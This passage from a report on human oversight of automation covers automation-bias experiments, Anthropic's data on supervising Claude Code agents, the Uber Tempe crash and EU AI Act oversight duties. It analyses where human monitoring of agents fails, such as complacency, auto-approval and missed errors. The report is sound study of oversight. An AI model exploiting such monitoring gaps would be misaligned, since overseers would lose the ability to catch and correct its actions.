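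Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, and it came from only two hours of automation. The loss was also limited to the one thing the software had done for them. People in all three groups kept their ability to diagnose faults, perhaps because they had kept looking at the readings to check the software.

An older experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a similar effect on decisions. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people who had done a planning task with automated advice took longer to decide than before when they had to do it alone. The effect was greatest for those who had used an expert system much like the life-support software that acted once the person agreed. Manzey and colleagues also cite a similar result from Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In that simulated control task, people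 had the most trouble returning to manual work when the automation had carried out actions for them.

The students in the life-support experiment were beginners, so the automation may have kept them from learning a skill rather than taken one away. These two effects look alike on a test, but the difference matters in a plant. A veteran at Yokkaichi who used to adjust the valves by hand can draw on that experience, while an operator hired after the AI took over never learned the job. Bainbridge anticipated this in 1983, when she wrote that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

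Organisations can lose skills too. Stein warns that a regulator whose staff leave routine checks to AI may keep up its output while losing the people who could tell when the AI was wrong. The same could happen at a retailer whose planners have not placed an order themselves for five years.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

These results suggest that the more a system does, the better and faster the work goes while it is functioning, but the worse people recover when it fails. The work improves partly because people can spend their time on other things, but this also means they know less about the current state of the process and get less practice. Researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree has further to fall.

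The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning criticised, is the main statistical support for the trade-off. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automation and checked whether performance rose or fell as automation increased. The benefit for routine work was fairly consistent. Of the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, 12 found that it improved with more automation, three found no relationship and one found that it worsened.

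Only nine of the experiments measured recovery, meaning how well people performed after the automation failed completely. With more automation, recovery was worse in five of them, about the same in three, and better in one. The life-support experiment is one of the five, so it is not additional evidence.

The meta-analysis also suggested that harm was most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. If so, advisory mode, which companies usually regard as the safe first stage, would already carry that risk. In the life-support experiment, however, a list of recommended actions did no more harm to manual skill than a diagnosis alone, and the loss appeared when the software began to act.

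Critics doubt that any of this carries over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off directly with licensed nuclear operators and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). They had already argued, in their reply to David Kaber, that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers should not expect to deduce how people will perform in a nuclear plant from how students perform on a small simulation.

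In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested that effect. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and reported that the results confirmed some findings from simpler laboratory studies.

The trade-off therefore seems to be a real risk, but it does not always occur. Licensed nuclear operators get regular simulator training, which may be why more automation did not hurt them. Few people who supervise trucks or orders get comparable training. A company cannot tell from a chart of automation levels how large the effect would be at its own plant. It would have to switch the agent off in a simulator and see how its operators cope.

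### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Letting people experience software failures during training has the best support. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, in which 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the same kind of life-support task. People who had never seen the software fail in training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. The follow-up with 88 students found that a failure had a stronger effect than a run of correct advice.

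Warnings do much less. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had all heard that the software could be wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions do not prevent automation bias, and they were sceptical of training as well. But Stein reports that aviation training can reduce the bias, especially if it includes deliberate failures, though it does not remove it.

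Bainbridge advised against making the live system fail now and then to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Simulators avoid this problem. A plant in advisory mode could also add known bad proposals to the queue, as a retailer can add wrong orders, as long as engineers keep any that operators approve from reaching the equipment. Neither method can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to cover general problem-solving as well as set responses.

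Regular manual operation is an old idea, but the evidence for it is less direct. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. Stein proposes periodic exercises in which safety reviewers work without AI. The life-support experiment supports the idea indirectly, since people who kept carrying out the actions themselves kept improving, but it did not test whether an hour of practice a week would be enough.

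Managers will naturally schedule manual practice for a calm day, when a mistake does little harm, so operators will practise steady running rather than recovery from a fault. Even so, if operators at Yokkaichi worked the two valves by hand for an hour a week, ENEOS would learn whether they could still run the column manually, though this would probably use some extra steam.

Better displays have helped less than hoped in some tests. Most of the students who missed the wrong diagnosis had all the necessary readings open. In the study of American clinicians, accuracy was still 9.1 points below its starting level when the biased AI's advice came with explanations, and the improvement over biased advice without explanations was not statistically significant. Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive as well as help people spot it.

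Displays that alert operators to a problem may work better than displays operators have to check. Bainbridge recommended that automatic controllers monitor their own unusual movements, so that normal readings would not hide failures. In the leaking boiler, an alarm would sound when the valve had opened much further than the demand for steam could explain, well before the water level fell. She also wanted alarms to handle basic monitoring for rare events, since people cannot, though someone must then notice if the alarm system itself stops working.

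Adaptive automation takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and hands some tasks back when things are quiet. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discussed it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (1992) as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks. It addresses two of the problems by giving the operator practice and a reason to stay informed. But an operator who receives a task back needs time to find out what has been happening, and a system that misjudged the operator's workload could return the task when the operator is already overloaded. The case for adaptive automation in industrial plants still rests more on argument than on results.

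Time to check may matter more than the level of automation. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated version of the system acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed period. Its users checked the diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had to carry out the actions themselves, and coped better when the automation failed completely. They could not speed things up by approving quickly, so they may have used the time to check. The result is only suggestive, because the groups worked under different time pressure and became much better with practice. It still gives companies a reason to try a compulsory pause before an agent's slower and more consequential actions.

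Adding a second reviewer is a common but poor solution. In experiments Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed another had checked. Personal accountability worked better, as people who felt answerable for their own decisions missed fewer problems and followed bad advice less often. Merely having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect.

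Training cannot make a person a useful safeguard against some failures. Bainbridge advised shutting the process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and relying on automatic protection for anything that develops within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build a process if its protection cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A person can reasonably take over when there are several minutes to work out what is wrong.

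### How programmers supervise coding agents

All these experiments lasted hours or days. The best recent data on how supervision changes over months come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic can see how its customers use the agent. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience.

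| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In the terms used for industrial plants, experienced users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that these users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary.

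The figures show a change of habit, but they cannot show that experienced users catch more errors. Part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically from the switch to auto-approval. A new user can stop a bad command by refusing to approve it, which does not count as an interruption. A user on auto-approval can stop the same command only by interrupting, but might be no more vigilant.

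Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. In other cases, they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

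Judging how well users detect errors requires knowing how many errors there were. Suppose that 32 per cent of interruptions are corrections in both groups, so that new users correct the agent in 1.6 turns out of 100 and experienced users in 2.9. If the new users' simple tasks contain 4 errors per 100 turns, they catch 40 per cent of them. If the experienced users' harder tasks contain 10 errors per 100 turns, they catch only 29 per cent, although they interrupt nearly twice as often. These error rates are invented, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may be taking on more challenging tasks. People who disliked the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group.

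In Anthropic's figures for its own staff, by contrast, fewer interventions went with better work. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Success rate is closer to what a supervisor cares about than a count of interruptions, but Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

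Anthropic concludes from its data that oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells the agent and approval prompts slow its customers down. The experiments give the conclusion some support, since people approve bad proposals too. But they also show that being in a position to intervene is not enough, since the 11 students who had every reading open in front of them still did not intervene.

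Anthropic points out that programmers, unlike plant operators, can test an agent's work, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. An error that the user misses while the agent is running may still turn up in testing, so live supervision does not have to be very good. Anthropic expects the change in habits to be slower or to take a different form where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

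In a plant, an agent's actions take effect immediately. A programmer can leave an agent alone for 45 minutes, roughly the length of the longest turns Anthropic recorded, then read the result and discard it, but an operator who leaves an agent alone with a distillation column for that long has to deal with whatever the column has done in the meantime. A plant's closest equivalent to a software test is a simulator, which has to be run before the agent moves a valve.

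## The Tempe crash and the accountability of human supervisors

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, produced the fullest public record of what can happen to a person who is paid to supervise a machine and misses its failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an avenue. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, was "on the loop", meaning that the software drove and her job was to watch the road and take over if it made a mistake.

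Supervising a self-driving car is much like supervising a distillation column, although a car's supervisor has seconds to intervene and a column's may have minutes. The Tempe crash left a more detailed record than either the Yokkaichi column or the Australian mines. The car recorded its decisions to fractions of a second, a camera filmed the operator's face, and investigators examined the employer's staffing decisions. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published most of this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

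### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) on a route that Uber had mapped in advance. Its main sensors were radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving normally | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
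| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; can no longer steer around it and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
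| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken over | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but could not predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its past movement and partly from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past movement. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training course prepared operators for this.

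### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software suppress braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. They defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

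If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Removing the one-second pause alone would have lowered the speed of the impact, but the car still could not have braked fully. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car's deceleration could increase at no more than 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s².

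The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly.

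After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so the conflict between the two systems was solvable. The plant equivalent of Uber's earlier decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking would be to disconnect an interlock because it interfered with the AI and rely on the operator instead, whereas ENEOS kept its interlocks active.

### What the operator could have done

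Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone, and it called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

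The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the finding on Vasquez contradicts the agency's own account of how badly people supervise automation. The finding and the account are compatible if a lapse can be both predictable and avoidable. But investigators have to judge which factor to call the cause and which to call contributory, because the car's data cannot determine this.

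### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It said that a new tablet had made the notes easier to record and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), some employees understood that Uber had removed the second person from its cars to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put the second person back.

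A second person might not have spotted Herzberg, since teams in monitoring experiments often do no better than individuals and the note-taker was often busy with the laptop. The stronger argument for a second person is the effect on the operator's behaviour. Two operators Uber fired for taking photographs on their phones told Wired they would never have done it with a colleague in the car.

Uber also had a camera filming every operator, which gave it another way to discourage phone use, but managers rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom they retrained nine and fired nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who received a performance award for late 2017. Uber knew from the 18 cases that operators were using their phones, but it checked too little video to know how many.

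When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and used a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard to soften an impact.

### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, decided whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence too weak or the criminal law unsuited to a company's staffing and design decisions. She returned the question of other charges to the local office.

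In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that road-safety advocates objected to charging only her, and not her employer, the car's maker or the people who designed the road.

In July 2023, before trial, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame and that, with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only" (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

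Uber did face other consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with her parents and son. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and it laid off nearly 300 staff in Tempe. But because Uber settled, no jury decided its share of the fault. The safety board's report does not assign blame either, and federal law bars its use as evidence in civil claims for damages.

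### A jury that divided the fault

A Florida jury divided fault between a driver and a company in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend.

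On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm WSHB, it was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry on the case is from July. A Florida bill that would have limited such liability died in committee in March, Electrek reported.

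One argument on appeal concerns supervisors in general. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which backs Tesla, stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and says that punishing the company has no legal basis. But a company can behave badly even when it bears less than half of the fault, so Tesla's share does not determine whether its conduct deserved punishment. The appeal court may still decide that the conduct did not deserve it.

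The Arizona and Florida outcomes differ partly because the Arizona case was criminal and the Florida case was civil. A criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. The companies also had different relationships with the drivers. Tesla sold McGee a car and could only influence how he used it, but Uber chose Vasquez's shifts, her colleagues and how often anyone checked on her. An operator in a plant is in Vasquez's position, so the employer bears more responsibility than Tesla did.

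### Is anyone responsible when a machine learns?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. But if a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict it, so it would be unfair to blame either. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

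The Tempe crash does not fit that description very well. The software's shifting classifications may have been hard to predict, but engineers had chosen to discard an object's past movement, delay braking and disable Volvo's system. A reinforcement-learning controller that finds a combination of valve movements nobody had thought of is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned with the opposite problem, in which blame falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects a technological system's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

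Vasquez fits this description in part. She was the only person charged, although other people had removed her colleague and the car's emergency braking. But she had real control, since she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She also knew the rule against phones, and the show was playing for the whole trip. Elish's idea applies better to an operator who misses an agent's mistake while dealing with an alarm on another unit, or who, like some students in the life-support experiment, checks the readings and still misses the problem.

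Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to remain in control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings, which they call tracking. Second, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

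Uber's car failed the first condition because its software did not properly account for a person crossing the road, an obvious reason to slow down. The second is harder to judge because Vasquez knew her duties but had no say in the braking rules, while the engineers understood those rules but were not watching the road. An emergency stop button would not by itself satisfy either condition. A designer might help satisfy both, even without ever seeing the control room.

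Other philosophers deny that there is any gap. Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that responsibility depends on the arrangements people choose, and that the technology does not force them to excuse designers and managers. A company that cannot predict an agent's behavior can still be answerable for deciding to use the agent and for the limits and protection the company put in place.

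This reply seems right for industrial agents, because someone always decides to connect the agent to the equipment. In practice, though, people who are answerable in principle may never be held to account by a court or employer. At Uber, different people wrote the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator and neglected the video. Each could say that another safeguard should have prevented the crash.

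### Four questions about a plant operator

Before blaming a boiler operator who missed an agent's bad change to the water flow, an investigator could ask whether the operator had the authority, information, time and training to prevent the damage.

| | The operator in Tempe | The boiler operator | Who must explain a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could take over at once by steering or braking | Can the operator stop the agent without phoning a manager? | Whoever wrote the site rules |
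| Information | Had a clear view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Does the screen show what the agent changed and what happened next? | Whoever chose the displays and alarms |
| Time | Had two to four seconds if watching | Can one person with six other units notice and act before the drum runs dry? | Whoever set the staffing and operating limits |
| Training | Had at least three weeks, including practice with pedestrians in the road | Has the operator practised with an agent that fails, and run the boiler by hand? | Whoever approved the operator for the job |

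If the answer to any of these questions is no, more of the responsibility falls on the people who designed the job. For example, the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask if they could stop the AI had a working switch but may have lacked clear authority to use it.

This test counts against Vasquez, who had the authority and training, could see the road and would have had time to intervene if she had been looking. Her failure does not clear Uber, because moral responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided like a jury's percentages of fault, and one person's serious lapse does not reduce an employer's duty to plan for lapses. Uber also had to consider whether an ordinary person could stay attentive through a whole shift watching software that usually worked.

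### What logs and named owners can settle

Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the Tempe crash, but the tablet's log showed no input from her and no event that required it. Streaming records showed that a television show was playing on her account at the time.

They did not settle which device she was looking at. The camera could not see the bottom of the console. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, while her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee and the show was playing on the passenger seat. Her eyes were off the road either way, so the difference matters more for blame than for safety. An employer that messages someone who is supposed to be watching the road has contributed to the distraction.

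A recording can also mislead. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief initially said that the collision would have been difficult to avoid. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than the video suggested. A police officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. Polk also doubted the video and asked for an expert to determine what the driver should have seen. Someone investigating a boiler failure would similarly need to know what appeared on the operator's screen, since a central database may contain readings that the operator never saw.

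Because the software was proprietary, police and federal investigators needed Uber's help to interpret its data. A plant that buys an agent could avoid this dependence on the supplier by contractually requiring logs that an outsider can read.

Logs can't show what would have happened with a second operator, or whether it was reasonable to remove one. To judge that decision, investigators need a record of who made it, what risks they considered and which warnings they received. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests and had given the duties to its head of operations, who was also responsible for running the cars.

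Naming an owner for each decision right helps because it identifies who must explain a decision, but being named doesn't prove that the owner was at fault. A company could misuse the practice by making a junior engineer the owner of an agent's operating limits without letting that engineer narrow them. The engineer would then be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had no authority to prevent. A named owner needs the power to refuse a change and the budget for a second operator if the agent needs one.

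### Withdrawing authority on one kind of road

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board to blame, so when they made mistakes on Californian freeways, the state acted against the company. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" after several drove into construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a video had also shown one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

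The ban applies to commercial rides and driverless tests (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), but the cars may still use other roads. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every US area where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

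The restriction covers more than the fault, since most freeway driving does not involve a construction zone. That is reasonable if the cars cannot reliably recognise the zones, because a rule against entering them would require the cars to recognise them. A plant whose agent mishandles start-up could likewise remove the agent's authority over start-up and leave it in control during steady running, provided that something other than the agent determines when start-up has begun.

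California could act with this precision because it had issued permits with conditions it could change. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars after the company refused to apply for a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require one. Arizona's governor could only react after Herzberg's death, by suspending all of Uber's testing. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, Waymo's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, so the burden is on Waymo to show that its cars are ready to return.

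## Oversight rules in European law and nuclear regulation

California's regulator restricted Waymo's cars after they made mistakes. European law requires some companies to arrange human oversight before they put an AI system into use, and nuclear regulators expect a plant's owner to justify using an AI before it can affect the reactor.

The main European law is the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A refinery that buys an agent from a supplier is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

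### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 applies to providers. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must supply it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
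- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

These rules do not require a person to approve each action. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop can satisfy the article. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

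The last item, a halt "in a safe state", requires a fallback as well as a stop button, because just switching off the boiler agent could leave the valve stuck.

The duty on automation bias is much easier to meet. A warning in the manual might be enough, since the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the problem. Many people in the life-support experiment followed bad advice despite a warning. Training overseers with examples of the agent failing would protect the boiler better, but Article 14 does not mention it.

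According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

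If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A plant therefore has to decide in advance who can order a suspension at any hour. If operators phoned for permission first, as some did at Yokkaichi, a European employer might struggle to show that those operators had the necessary authority.

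An operator needs authority, information, training and time to prevent damage. Articles 14 and 26 mention the first three explicitly but only imply time, in the words "effectively" and "support". Neither article limits how many machines one person may watch, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company could therefore appoint a well-trained supervisor with full authority and then give that person too much to do.

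Penalties under the Act apply to "operators", which here means companies such as providers and deployers, not the people in the control room. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining a supervisor, or a prosecutor from charging one under other laws.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

An industrial AI system can be high-risk in two main ways. The first is if it is a "safety component" of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or pressure equipment, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is if it is a safety component in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

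*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and rewrote the definition. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

That exception matters in a plant, where nearly every agent's purpose is optimisation. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a lift's door controller, which the maker may intend only to improve efficiency but which could injure someone if it went wrong. The table combines examples from that guidance with others from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

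| Where the AI works | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure equipment | Predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown | |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | |
| Cloud computing centre | Controls the fire alarms | Predicts load on the network |
| Drinking water | Acts as a pressure sensor | |
| Gas pipeline | | Predicts maintenance needs while separate safety systems keep working |
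| Heating plant | | Patrols as a robot that can detect problems but not act on them |
| Electricity grid | Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warns the control centre of a possible outage |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart because both systems look for problems and alert a person. The Commission leaves out the outage warning because it is one precaution among several, does not act by itself and only adds to the operator's options. It also leaves out a human-supervised forecast of grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that a wrong forecast could affect the electricity supply.

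Applying these examples to the cases already described involves some guesswork. An AI that cools a data centre to save energy would probably fall outside the high-risk category if the local controls could prevent overheating without it. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not qualify as critical infrastructure, because the list does not include chemical production. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, depending on how the supplier sold it and what could happen if it failed. An ordering agent that buys stock for a shop is not high-risk on either ground.

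Independent interlocks may therefore change a system's legal category as well as reduce its danger. If the boiler's low-water cut-off works without the agent, the company can argue that the agent's failure would not endanger anyone, but this argument fails if the cut-off and the agent share a sensor.

Whether a system acts or only advises may also affect its category. If a company let the outage-warning system switch loads itself, one of the Commission's reasons for leaving it out would no longer apply, even though the software might be identical. The Japanese guidelines treat the move from advice to control similarly. But in the psychology experiments, people often followed bad advice, so having a person make the final decision is a doubtful reason for exempting a system from oversight duties.

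All these examples rest on draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. A company near the boundary should not treat them as settled.

A plant can also turn someone else's software into a high-risk system. If it uses a general-purpose language model to shut down a pressure vessel, the plant becomes the provider and takes on the duties in Article 14. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Plants that build agents on bought-in models should therefore read the supplier's terms before they design the agent.

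### When the rules take effect

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed both because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will take full effect in 2028. Two other laws, on machines and defective products, start earlier.

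| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 26 kept their wording but do not yet bind anyone. A weaker duty already applies to providers and deployers of any kind of AI, who must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Since July 2026, they have not had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

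Older systems may be exempt for much longer, because the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole model once one unit has been lawfully sold, so a supplier that sells a single agent in 2027 can go on selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

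This rule works better for a pump than for an agent whose authority grows. Suppose a water company installs an agent in 2027 that recommends pump settings, and in 2029 lets it change them directly. If the company rewrites the software to remove the approval step, that looks like a significant change in design. If it only turns on a setting that was there from the start, the supplier could argue that the design is the same. The risk changes equally in both cases, so a sensible regulator would consider the agent's authority as well as its code.

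### A supervisor for driverless machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a person on the loop for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", defined as remote monitoring that need not be permanent.

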